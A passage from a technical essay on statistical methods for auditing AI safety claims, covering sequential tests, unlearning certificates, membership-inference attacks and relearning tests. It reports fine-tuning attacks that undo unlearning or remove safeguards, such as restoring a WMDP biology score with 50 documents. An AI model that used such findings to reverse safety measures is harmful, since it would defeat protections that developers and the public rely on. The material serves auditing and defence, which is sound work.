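The larger problem for audits is repeated training. To test a claim about a procedure ("our unlearning method removes this capability"), the auditor has to run the procedure several times, and all the prompts answered by one resulting model share that model's luck. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

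1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per run and ρ is the correlation between results within a run. With 500 prompts per run and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 50.9, so five runs carry the information of about 49 independent prompts. Here is what the same 2,500 prompts are worth if the auditor spreads them over more runs:

| Design | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|
| 5 runs of 500 prompts | 49 |
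| 25 runs of 100 prompts | 229 |
| 50 runs of 50 prompts | 424 |
| 250 runs of 10 prompts | 1,316 |

Adding prompts to the five runs is almost useless, because any number of them is equivalent to at most 50 independent prompts. If none of the 2,500 prompts produced a failure, an auditor who ignored the runs would report an upper bound of 0.12% on the failure rate. But the 2,500 prompts are equivalent to only about 49 independent ones, which would support a bound of about 6%. This is a rough guide. For the final figure, Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

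The usual corrections are also unreliable with few runs. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, a common rule of thumb is to use about 50 clusters, and tests with 11 to 20 clusters have Type I error rates of 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%. An audit based on five runs could therefore accuse honest developers more often than its stated error rate implies.

Unlearning studies often repeat the wrong step. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, note that researchers commonly train one model and then unlearn from it several times with different random seeds. To see what this misses, they trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. If I is the number of trained models, J is the number of unlearning runs on each, and ρ is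 the share of the variance that comes from training, the variance of the average result is

(σ²/I) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

where σ² is the variance of a single result. For a method called UNSIR, about half of the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class came from training. Ten unlearning runs on one trained model would therefore reduce the variance by about 44%, while one run on each of ten trained models would reduce it by 90%.

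The usual practice of repeating a method on one trained model is most misleading when the method has no randomness of its own. Lanyon and colleagues tested a corrected version of one such method, SSD. Repeating it on one model would make it look perfectly consistent, but its accuracy on the forgotten class had a typical standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across trained models. To estimate that accuracy with a 95% interval 2 points wide, an auditor would need about 1,750 trained models on average, whereas 12 would be enough for another method, Bad Teacher.

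These numbers come from small image models, and pretraining a large language model even 12 times is impractical. But many claims concern fine-tuning, which takes far less compute. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with a billion parameters on TOFU's fictitious facts in about ten minutes. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its language-model experiments with four seeds. The results stayed close together for the first few unlearning steps and then spread out, so an auditor deciding how many runs to do should measure the variation at the end of unlearning.

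Attacks have random seeds too. The rewritten biology claim concerns a single released model, but the accuracy in it is an average over the attack's random choices. Each attack run is therefore a cluster, and the auditor needs several runs.

### Trying many attacks

An auditor who combines six kinds of attack with five learning rates, four datasets and three training lengths has 360 settings to test. If the claim is true but the model is right at the claimed threshold, testing each setting at the 5% level will produce about 18 rejections by chance. If the tests are independent, at least one false rejection is almost certain, so an auditor who reports the lowest p-value uncorrected would wrongly accuse nearly every honest developer whose model is that close to the threshold.

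One remedy is to choose the attack on one set of questions and test it once on another, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with separate sets of models. If the auditor also uses new random seeds, the final test has the usual 5% error rate no matter how many settings the auditor tried first. However, choosing the attack this way leaves less data for the final test, and if the first set is small, the auditor may choose a mediocre attack that happened to do well.

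The other remedy is to correct the threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 360 settings has to reach p < 0.00014. Detecting 30% accuracy against 25% would then take about 1,540 questions per setting instead of 480. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, also offers Holm's method, which is less strict after the first rejection. Holm's method doesn't make it easier to refute a claim that covers all the attacks, but it can help the auditor identify which attacks worked.

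Either way, the auditor has to count the attacks that failed, both here and in the adversary's budget.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Counting correct answers can't show whether fine-tuning changed a model's medical advice at all, or whether an unlearned model answers like its reference model. Comparing one answer from each model isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

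Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare samples of answers instead. The null hypothesis is that the answers come from the same distribution before and after a change. The test has four steps:

1. Sample k answers under each condition.
2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the similarity of every pair.
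3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and new answers, and summarise the difference in one number.
4. Shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate that number. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Shuffling works because, if the change had no effect, it makes no difference which group an answer came from. Shuffling also needs no further answers from the model, which are usually the main expense.

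In one case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a medical question and told them to act in various roles. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, five of the eight comparisons with non-medical roles, such as a comedian or a child, showed a significant change, while none of the eight with medical roles did. The smaller models did not show this pattern. Of all 72 comparisons, 18 were significant at the 5% level, compared with the three or four expected by chance alone.

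In another, they changed details of a patient's record that should affect advice about heart disease and others that shouldn't. Phi-3 looked best when they allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B looked best at 5%. They also compared several models' answers with GPT-4's and found significant differences for only two models. With so few samples, this doesn't show that the others behave like GPT-4.

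Customers can use the same approach to check which model a company is serving them. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares answers from a commercial service with answers from the model the service is supposed to be running.

For safety claims, a difference in distribution is only indirect evidence. The test can reject because of a harmless change in style, and it can miss a dangerous change that rarely shows up in the answers. If fine-tuning makes a model give a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, a sample of 100 answers will contain none about 90% of the time. The test is better suited to claims that a model matches a reference than to claims about rare failures.

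### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

The sample sizes so far assume that auditors fix them in advance. In practice, auditors look at the results as they arrive, follow up whatever seems promising and stop when they have seen enough. With ordinary p-values, this makes them reject true claims more often than the stated error rate allows. An auditor who checks after every prompt and stops only when the p-value falls below 5% will eventually reject a true claim.

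Anytime-valid tests avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a developer claims that a model refuses at least 95% of harmful requests, and the auditor suspects that the true rate is 80%. The auditor starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by the probability of the result under the suspicion, divided by its probability under the claim:

- If the model fails to refuse, the evidence is multiplied by 0.20/0.05 = 4.
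- If the model refuses, it is multiplied by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

If the model refuses exactly 95% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If it refuses more often, the auditor loses on average. The evidence is therefore an e-process, meaning that its expected value is never above 1 when the null hypothesis is true, whatever rule the auditor uses to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. At α = 5%, the auditor may stop and reject the claim as soon as the evidence reaches 20.

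Three failures in a row are enough, since 4³ = 64. Four failures and 16 refusals give evidence of about 16, just short of the threshold, but one more failure raises it to 65. If the true refusal rate is 80%, the auditor will need a little over 21 prompts on average.

The choice of 80% as the suspected refusal rate affects the test's power but doesn't raise its Type I error. A model that refuses 90% of the time also breaks the claim, but when the auditor tests such a model, the evidence against the claim tends to shrink slowly, and the auditor will probably never reject. A better test updates its suspected rate from the earlier results.

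González and colleagues applied this kind of test to differential privacy, using a kernel measure of the distance between two sets of outputs. They detected violations with a few hundred samples, where earlier methods had used 50,000, and caught faulty versions of DP-SGD before a single training run had finished.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) did the same for fine-tuning that removes safeguards. The researchers made ten corrupted versions of each of three models and scored the answers for toxicity. A small neural network learned to tell each corrupted model's scores from the original's, and the test bet on the network's predictions for the next batch. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected nearly 80% of changes even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. When nothing had changed, its false alarm rate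 was less than 5% over 4,000 samples. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count as violations.

An auditor can combine anytime-valid tests across attacks. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) describes work on functions that merge several such tests into one, the simplest of which is an average. If an auditor averages the evidence from 360 attacks and only one is effective, the evidence from that attack has to reach 7,200 (20 × 360) on its own. In the refusal example, this would take about 64 prompts with that attack instead of 21, so the 359 useless attacks only about triple the number of prompts the effective one needs.

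A related method, from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound holds no matter when the tester stops. The paper's experiment repeatedly samples 3,000 of 4,961 recorded sessions, so the true chance is known. These sessions are drawn at random, unlike those of a determined attacker.

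### When an auditor may declare a pass

Refuting a claim early is easier than passing it early. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* by giving the audit two null hypotheses.

The model's null hypothesis is that the system's average score is at least a threshold q on every subgroup of inputs above a minimum size, such as 5% of all inputs. Rejecting it means the auditor has found evidence that at least one such subgroup scores below q on average.

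The auditor's null hypothesis is that their search will succeed, meaning that within m observations it reaches subgroups whose average score is below q and stays on such subgroups from then on. If the auditor rejects this hypothesis, the system has passed this particular audit.

The null hypothesis about the model has to cover every subgroup of requests because the auditor chooses what to test next based on earlier results. If a developer claims only a 95% refusal rate averaged over a whole pool of requests, an auditor who keeps picking the hardest ones may see a rate of 80% without contradicting the claim. An adaptive search therefore needs a claim that covers each sizeable category of request.

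Zhou and colleagues test the model's null with a likelihood ratio like the one in the refusal example and develop three variations. The first estimates the suspected failure rate from earlier observations. The second spreads the initial stake over many possible starting points, because an auditor may need a while to find the weak spot and losses from that period would otherwise weaken the evidence. The third combines both.

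Rejecting the auditor's null takes more observations. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the m-th observation, no anytime-valid test can reject it with probability above α, even when it is false. Until then, an auditor who is about to find a failure may have the same results as one who never will. An auditor therefore cannot declare a pass before using the whole budget, however good the results look.

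From the m-th observation on, the auditor bets in the other direction. With a threshold of 95% and a suspected refusal rate of 99%, each refusal multiplies the evidence by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. If m is 40, the fastest possible pass takes 73 refusals in a row, starting at the 40th prompt, whereas three failures at the start would have been enough to refute the claim.

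The auditor can run both tests without correcting for multiple testing. If the search settles on a failing subgroup, then such a subgroup exists, so the two nulls can't both be true and at most one rejection can be a mistake.

A pass still means only that this search didn't find a failure. It becomes evidence that the system is robust everywhere if the search is consistent, meaning that it eventually settles on subgroups that score below q whenever a failing subgroup exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. Random sampling combined with a good enough predictor of the scores can meet the condition, and so can some algorithms that balance exploring new inputs against returning to weak ones.

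In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated the results so that they knew the true accuracy. The accuracy threshold was 85%. Accuracy in biology and physics always met it, while accuracy in chemistry ranged from 92–96% in the robust system down to 25–40% in the worst one. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, with m = 40, and they ran 100 simulations of each condition. The auditor chose from the existing questions in one version, and a language model wrote new ones in the other.

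The combined test had the highest power of the four. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reject the model's null hypothesis after 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance often missed the weakness and passed the system. That result was statistically correct for the audit they ran, but it could easily mislead a reader. No method reported a failure in the robust system. Changing m to 10 or 70 made little difference.

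The second experiment audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from hospital notes. It compared the system with human annotators on 81 notes and 28 categories, such as housing and substance use, for a total of 2,268 comparisons. They agreed 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor could use up to 400 comparisons and didn't know which category each one belonged to. Over 40 simulations, the combined test again had the highest power and needed the fewest comparisons, except for an auditor who knew in advance where the system was weak. The adaptive search increasingly sampled the weak categories (the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the search sampled it was −0.84).

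These experiments concern ordinary errors in a known pool of inputs, where a consistent search is realistic. A safety claim that covers every fine-tuning attack within a budget is much harder to pass in this sense, because no known search is guaranteed to find the best attack. The model's null applies better to safety claims. If a developer claims a refusal rate for every sizeable category of request, an auditor can choose prompts freely, stop at any time and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim.

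## Testing whether training data has been removed

A developer who claims that training data has been removed can sometimes support the claim with a certificate that states an ε. In July 2026, Sarmasarkar and colleagues published an audit for these certificates. It adapts the one-run privacy audit to unlearned models and, like the original, produces a lower bound on ε.

### Guessing what the model forgot

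The auditor sets aside a pool of data and divides it into m batches, which can be as small as one example each. The rest of the training data is the retain set. Each run then has four steps:

1. Choose half of the batches at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set plus the chosen half, then use the developer's unlearning algorithm to remove that half again.
3. Examine the unlearned model and guess which batches were in the chosen half. The auditor guesses "in" for r/2 batches and "out" for another r/2, and abstains on the rest.
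4. Count the correct guesses. This count is the overlap score, and random guessing gives r/2 on average.

The auditor first does practice runs in which the chosen half is known. For each example, they record how confident the model is in the correct label. They fit one bell curve to the confidence values from runs where the example was in the chosen half and another to the values from runs where it wasn't. In the real runs, they check which curve fits each batch better. If confidence doesn't follow a bell curve, the attack gets weaker but the bound stays valid.

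The auditor also knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Most attackers know less, but the test is still fair because the guarantees of the certified algorithms in the study also hold against an adversary with this knowledge.

Now suppose the certificate is true, with δ = 0. Whichever half the auditor chose, the unlearned model is within ε of a model retrained on the retain set. The retain set never changes, so this is the same retrained model every time, and any two unlearned models are within 2ε of each other. The auditor's guesses depend on the chosen half only through the unlearned model, so they obey the same limit. For any set of guesses t and any two halves s and s′,

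P[guesses = t | half s] ≤ e^(2ε) × P[guesses = t | half s′]

This is the definition of local differential privacy, a version of differential privacy in which the secret is a single input (here, the choice of half). Let N be the number of possible halves. They are all equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the probability of any particular half, once the auditor has seen the model, is at most

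e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + N − 1)

There are 20 ways to choose half of six batches. At ε = 1, the unlearned model can therefore raise the probability of the true half from 5% to at most 28%.

If c(u) of the N halves agree with the auditor's guesses in exactly u places, the probability of an overlap score of u is at most c(u) times the expression above. The Chernoff bound then limits the probability that the average score over all the runs is as high as the one observed. The lower bound on ε is the value at which this limit reaches 5%.

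### Why the bounds can be so large

The highest bound in the study is 142.5, from an audit with 3,000 guesses per run. The formula implies that a bound this high requires only about 71% of the guesses to be correct. In an ordinary one-run privacy audit, 71% accuracy would give a bound of at most about 0.9.

A differential privacy guarantee weakens as more examples are deleted, while an unlearning certificate applies the same ε to forget sets of any size. A privacy auditor who checks one example at a time therefore tests a much weaker guarantee than the developer made, and gets a loose bound.

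An auditor can combine the evidence from thousands of guesses to test the certificate. A random guesser would get 71% of 3,000 guesses right with probability about 1 in 10^124, or e^(−285). Under the certificate, access to the unlearned model can increase that probability by a factor of at most e^(2ε). If the auditor routinely reaches 71%, 2ε must be at least about 285.

A pairwise test, which only has to distinguish two unlearned models with different forget sets, can't produce numbers like this. The highest bound it can give depends on the number of runs, as in the privacy audits described earlier. Sarmasarkar and colleagues calculate that with ten runs, even a pairwise auditor that made no mistakes would get a bound of zero.

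Abstaining on batches the auditor is unsure of can raise the bound, but making fewer guesses also lowers the highest possible bound. For one method, the bound was 81 with 1,000 guesses, 90 with 2,000, 80 with 3,000 and 67 with 4,000. An auditor has to fix the number of guesses in advance or choose it on separate runs.

### What the audit found

The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and a small network that classified about 55% of new images correctly. The pool held 4,500 images, each its own batch. A second set of experiments used a small character-level model of Shakespeare's plays, with the lines of 33 roles divided into 400 batches and 100 guesses per run. None of these methods has a guarantee that applies to the models in the study:

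| Method | CIFAR-100, pool chosen at random | CIFAR-100, pool from mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the model's loss to estimate how the weights would have differed without the forget set, then adjusts them to match and adds noise. The method has a proven guarantee for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound of 142.5 doesn't contradict the proof, but it shows that a developer can't use the proof to support a claim about a network like this one.

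Adding more noise lowers the bound but also reduces accuracy. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues made the noise ten times larger, the bound fell from 142.5 to 0.20, and accuracy on new images fell from 51% to 19%.

Gradient ascent changes the weights so that the model does worse on the forget set. In these experiments, it was followed by some fine-tuning on the retain set. With the random pool, the model classified 59% of the forget set correctly after either gradient ascent or plain fine-tuning, compared with 53% or 54% of new images. An auditor who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the model had forgotten most of what it had learned specifically from the forget set.

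The bounds near 80 measure how much this attack could detect and don't estimate the true ε. Plain fine-tuning and gradient ascent add no noise, so almost nothing random is left once the starting weights and data order are fixed. The true ε of such a method is then infinite unless the method reproduces the retrained model exactly. The bounds also aren't comparable between datasets, because the same formula would give about 1,040 for perfect guesses on CIFAR-100 and about 34 on Shakespeare.

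The choice of forget set can decide the result. Another method alternates between fine-tuning on the retain set and gradient ascent on the forget set. With the most frequent ascent steps, its bound was 0 when the pool came from separate classes and about 100 when the pool was random. Sarmasarkar and colleagues suggest that a random forget set shares many features with the retained images, which leaves traces the auditor can exploit. A certificate has to hold for both kinds of forget set, so the higher bound applies.

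### What a bound near zero leaves open

Methods with valid certificates did far better. One of them, model clipping, repeatedly limits the size of the weights and adds noise, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. The audit's bound on ε was about zero in every setting, including one where the claimed ε was 100,000.

That last result is much less informative than it looks, because the auditor used only six batches of 750 images for certified methods. Even if they had identified the right half in all 100 runs, the formula would have given a bound on ε of about 3.2. The audit could have refuted a claim that ε is 1, but not a claim that it is 10, let alone 100,000. For uncertified methods, the highest possible bound was about 1,040, so some of the gap between certified and uncertified methods comes from the difference in audits.

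The audit used so few batches because noise hides the effect of any single batch, so the auditor has to consider all the batches together and practise on every possible half. This takes 1,000 practice runs for six batches and is impossible for thousands of batches. To see whether guessing batch by batch would work, Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried it on a version of model clipping with too little noise for any certificate. The bounds were 0.112 and 0.007 after a single unlearning step, so this kind of attack may be too weak to find what remains.

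Rewind-to-delete, the other certified method, returns to an earlier checkpoint, trains from there without the forget set and adds noise at the end. It also got low bounds. But its proof requires the developer to process the whole dataset at every training step, and the resulting model classified only about 4% of images correctly, so it had learned little that it could forget.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues used tiny convex problems to find out whether such low bounds come from good unlearning or a weak audit. In these problems, the attacker could inspect the model's weights directly and run 200,000 tests. They audited one method that makes a Newton-style correction and adds noise, and another that only adds noise to the trained model. At a claimed ε of 5, the bounds were 0.29 for the Newton-style method and 1.45 for the other. At a claimed ε of 100, they were 2.3 and 10.2, and 10.2 is the highest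 bound that 200,000 tests can show.

The attack was close to ideal here, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from conservative proofs. The Newton-style method adds enough noise to hide the largest error its proof allows. In the best case the researchers could construct, the real error was 22% of that maximum. With a different loss function it was about 0.003%, and the bound was zero. This makes it plausible that model clipping also removes more than it guarantees. However, the attack in the neural network experiments may still have been weak, because the auditor saw only the model's confidence on each image.

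Another limitation of the main audit is that it assumes δ = 0, while the certificates allow a small positive δ. With a positive δ, the formula gains a term that multiplies δ by the number of possible sets of guesses. For the large CIFAR-100 audits, that number is well over 10^1,900, so even a tiny δ makes the bound meaningless.

A simpler argument, which the paper doesn't use, avoids this. A retrained model has seen none of the pool, so an auditor who guesses from it is right only by chance. If p is the probability of reaching a given score by chance, the definition limits the probability of reaching that score with the unlearned model to e^ε × p + δ. The probability of getting 71% of 3,000 guesses right by chance is practically zero, so under a claim of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the auditor would have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing that well in any one run. The results for the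 uncertified methods therefore don't seem to depend on setting δ to zero.

### Attacks on individual examples

Most unlearning methods come without a certificate, and researchers usually test them by trying to identify forgotten examples one at a time. U-LiRA, from Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, treats this as a hypothesis test for each example. The null hypothesis is that the example was never in the training data, and the alternative is that the model learned it and then unlearned it. The auditor trains many models of both kinds and fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in the example. The test statistic is the likelihood ratio

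P(observed confidence | learned, then unlearned) / P(observed confidence | never seen)

Earlier attacks applied one rule to every example, such as guessing that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it was low. This works badly because some examples have low loss even on a model that never trained on them.

The older attacks made unlearning look more effective than it was. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers and applied each unlearning method to every classifier with 40 different forget sets, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best older attack identified training examples with over 78% accuracy. After the two most effective unlearning methods, the older attack's accuracy fell below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. U-LiRA's margin over guessing was two to three times as large as the older attack's. Both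 attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, though, so an attack that needs less compute may be good enough for choosing between methods, even if it can't show that any of them works.

They repeated the test on Google's large language model PaLM 2, after fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 special ones (random strings, invented personal details and false answers to simple questions). When they tried to remove the personal details or the false answers by further fine-tuning on the rest, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80%. This experiment was much smaller, and the auditor fitted each curve to just ten models. The paper reports 2,400 models, apparently by multiplying two groups of 20, but the procedure it describes needs only 120 unlearned ones.

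The random strings, by contrast, were hardest to detect after two rounds of unlearning and then became easier to detect again, because the model had begun to assign them a lower probability than a model that had never seen them would. A test that only checks whether the model does badly on the forget set would count this as steadily better forgetting. Unlearning can also expose other people's data. U-LiRA did better after one unlearning method than before it on nearly 70% of the retained images tested.

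Even U-LiRA can miss a failure if the auditor tests it on the wrong examples. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, point out that a language model can often predict a text it has never seen, so training on that text may make little detectable difference, even before unlearning. Their version, U-LiRA+, plants mislabelled texts as canaries, since a model is unlikely to predict the wrong labels unless it has memorised them.

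The tests used two language models with about 1.4 billion parameters. One experiment used gradient ascent to unlearn the texts and set the attack's false-positive rate at 0.1%. Under U-LiRA, the share of forgotten texts that the attack identified fell from 21.01% to 1.63%, but U-LiRA+ still identified 17.23%. Without allowing for chance, that rate implies an ε of at least ln(0.1723/0.001), or about 5.1. Retraining from scratch did remove the canaries.

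However, retraining doesn't protect the deleted texts from someone who has both versions of the model. In another experiment with 64 candidate texts, Du and colleagues compared each text's loss before and after retraining, and on average identified more than 27 deleted texts for one wrong guess. This result wouldn't refute a certificate, which covers only the model after unlearning, but a person who asked for deletion might reasonably expect more protection.

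### Comparing outputs with a retrained model

An auditor can also compare the outputs of an unlearned model with those of a retrained one directly. The usual tool is a kernel two-sample test. A kernel is a function k that scores how similar two outputs are, and the test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

average k within model A's outputs + average k within model B's outputs − 2 × average k between the two

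The statistic is close to zero if both models produce the same distribution of outputs. Ribero explains that it is good at detecting broad shifts, such as images that are all slightly brighter, but can miss odd behavior that appears only in response to one very specific prompt, which is the kind of trace training data can leave.

Google's kernel tests, which Ribero and two colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, therefore combine several measures of difference. The most relevant one for unlearning is the hockey-stick divergence,

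the largest value of P[A ∈ S] − e^ε × P[B ∈ S] over all sets of outputs S

Under an unlearning certificate with parameters ε and δ, the probability of any outcome from the unlearned model is at most e^ε times its probability from a model retrained without the removed data, plus δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped. A test based on this bound does not flag differences that the certificate allows. In one privacy audit, new tests of this kind detected a faulty algorithm with a few thousand samples, while an earlier tool needed millions.

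Choosing a reference model remains a problem even with better statistics, so the team also ran the relative test, which compares the unlearned model with both the retrained model and the original. The only approximate method that passed fine-tunes the model on the forget set with random labels. Plain fine-tuning, pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening all failed, although Ribero cautions that the team used simplified versions of them.

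Forget quality, the TOFU benchmark's comparison with a retrained model, is simpler. For each question about a forgotten author, the auditor computes a truth ratio, which divides the probability the model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to a correct one. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's, and a high p-value counts as a pass.

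The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With n questions, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions, so the two models' distributions can differ by up to 30 percentage points and still pass. The largest has 400 questions, which lowers the limit to just under 10 points. The test also ignores which question each ratio belongs to, so a model that retains some facts well and does unnaturally badly on others could match the retrained model overall.

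### Tests without retraining

Two tests from 2026 avoid training any new models. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that training on a group of examples makes the model's responses to them statistically dependent on one another. The auditor randomly splits part of the forget set in half and measures the dependence between the model's internal activations on the two halves, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure. The auditor repeats this for data known to be in the training set and data known to be outside it. The model passes if the forget set's dependence resembles that of the outside data more than that of the training data.

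With this test, Zhang and colleagues found another case in which a failed attack looked like successful forgetting. They removed 10% of the images from a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested 100 random groups of 1,000 forgotten images:

| Model | Success rate of a standard membership attack | Accuracy on the forget set | Groups that looked untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.30 | 93.3% | 87% to 94% |
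| Random labels | 0.29 | 98.6% | 83% to 84% |
| SalUn | 0.29 | 98.5% | about 52% |
| Unroll | 0.30 | 99.2% | 3% to 4% |

The membership attack did no better on Unroll than on the retrained model, yet almost none of Unroll's groups looked untrained. Unroll's accuracy on the forget set was also suspicious, at about 6 points above the retrained model's. But accuracy was nearly as high for the random-label method, which did well on the independence test and, in a simplified form, was the only method to pass Google's test. Either these tests miss something that accuracy reveals, or the random-label method keeps accuracy on the forgotten images high for some other reason. I would not treat a pass on either test as proof of removal.

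The independence test also doesn't keep false accusations to a chosen rate. Even on the retrained models, it classified 6% to 13% of the groups as trained. It was noticeably less accurate on an older type of network.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that membership attacks are the wrong tool for this job altogether. An attack learns to separate training examples from examples the model has never seen, but forgotten examples may resemble neither. If the attack then labels them "never seen", the auditor can mistake its confusion for forgetting. Their alternative, statistical membership inference, assumes that the model's internal features for the forget set are a mixture,

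features of forgotten data ≈ (1 − ρ) × features of training data + ρ × features of unseen data

and estimates ρ, the share that looks unseen. There is no null hypothesis, only an estimate with a range from resampling.

Perfect forgetting should give ρ = 100%, but fully retrained models scored between 90% and 94% with the better version of the method, so an auditor still needs some idea of what a retrained model would score. Approximate methods scored lower, at 55% to 69% for plain fine-tuning and 62% to 78% for SCRUB, one of the methods that had done best against U-LiRA. The weak point is the assumption that forgotten examples are a mixture of trained and unseen data. If they resemble neither, as Sun and colleagues argue, the assumption fails.

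The same experiments show that some attacks, if taken at face value, would lead an auditor to accuse a developer who had fully removed the data. When a model is retrained without the forget set, every example in that set should be classified as unseen. RULI, a 2025 attack that explicitly models the unlearning process, classified between 73% and 90% of the examples in the main comparison as unseen. One older attack classified only 5% as unseen in one test.

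### What the tests cost

Here is what each test assumes and how many models the auditor has to train:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Reference | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap-score audit | The certificate holds at a given ε | A retrained model, but only in the proof | 60 for uncertified methods, 1,100 for model clipping |
| U-LiRA | The example was never in the training data | Models trained without the example | 256 trained and 10,240 unlearned, for images |
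| U-LiRA+ | The same, for a mislabelled example | Models retrained without the example | A separate set for every canary |
| RULI | The example was never in the training data | Models with known training data | 16 to 64 in the main comparison by Sun and colleagues |
| Kernel two-sample test | The outputs match those of a retrained model | A retrained model | At least 1 |
| Relative kernel test | The model is at least as close to a retrained model as to the original | A retrained model and the original | At least 1 |
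| TOFU forget quality | The truth ratios match those of a retrained model | A model fine-tuned on the retain set | 1 |
| Subset independence | No single null hypothesis for the verdict | Known training and unseen data | None |
| Statistical membership inference | None | Known training and unseen data | None |

For small models, the computing time is manageable. Each run of training and unlearning in the overlap-score audit took up to an hour on one graphics processor, and all the experiments together took about two weeks. Sun and colleagues report that training one extra image model for an attack took 41 minutes, while the better version of their test took about four seconds.

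Audits that require retraining are much more expensive for large language models. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than 100 million dollars to train. At that price, even the cheaper overlap-score audit, which needs 60 training runs, would cost about 6 billion dollars. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) also points out that retraining from scratch doesn't by itself show an outsider that the data is gone.

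Auditors can avoid most of this expense when the data entered the model during fine-tuning, because every run can start from the same pretrained model. Hayes and colleagues were able to test PaLM 2 this way, and TOFU uses fine-tuning to teach models its invented facts for the same reason. For data from the original training, an auditor has to use a much smaller model or a test that needs no retraining. Both of the no-retraining tests described here have been tried on image models, so their error rates on large language models are still unknown.

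## Testing whether a dangerous capability has been removed

A developer who claims to have removed a dangerous capability usually supports the claim with a multiple-choice score, often on WMDP. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions on subjects such as virology, reverse genetics and bioterrorism. The questions test facts that are harmless but related to dangerous expertise. O'Brien and colleagues point out that real biological risk may also depend on other abilities, such as using tools or interpreting images, so the score is only an indirect measure of capability.

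A fall to chance is weak evidence even that the model has lost the facts, as the RMU experiment at the start showed. RMU had lowered the biology score from 69.8% to 32.9%. Ataee and Triantafillou raised it to 69.4% by training the model for five passes over only 50 documents from the forget set. Fifty documents seem too few to have taught the model the answers to so many questions, so it had probably kept most of the knowledge, though this isn't certain without a control model.

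Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning: the model stops giving the information, its internal traces of the information get weaker, or it becomes equivalent to a model retrained without the data. They think that only the last is an adequate defence when the knowledge is hazardous, and that WMDP and similar benchmarks mostly measure the first. This standard may be too strict. Deeb and Roger (2024) acknowledge in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that safety may only require the information to be hard enough to reach, but they add that people tend to overestimate this difficulty.

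### Relearning tests

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures how much of the ability returns, or how quickly. If the knowledge was only suppressed, the model should regain it faster than a model learning the same material for the first time.

The simplest version fine-tunes the model on the forget set itself. *BLADE* (2026) reports that a single pass harmed the unlearning method with the best forgetting score in a comparison on TOFU. This shows that the unlearning is easy to undo, but not that the model had kept the facts, because training on the answers would teach them to any model.

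Distinguishing the recovery of a removed capability from new learning requires a control model. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) uses a retrained model as the control for image classifiers, and reports that models unlearned with one method relearned the forgotten images much faster than the control. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the delay in relearning as a score, and finds that some methods that do well on the usual measures are more vulnerable to relearning.

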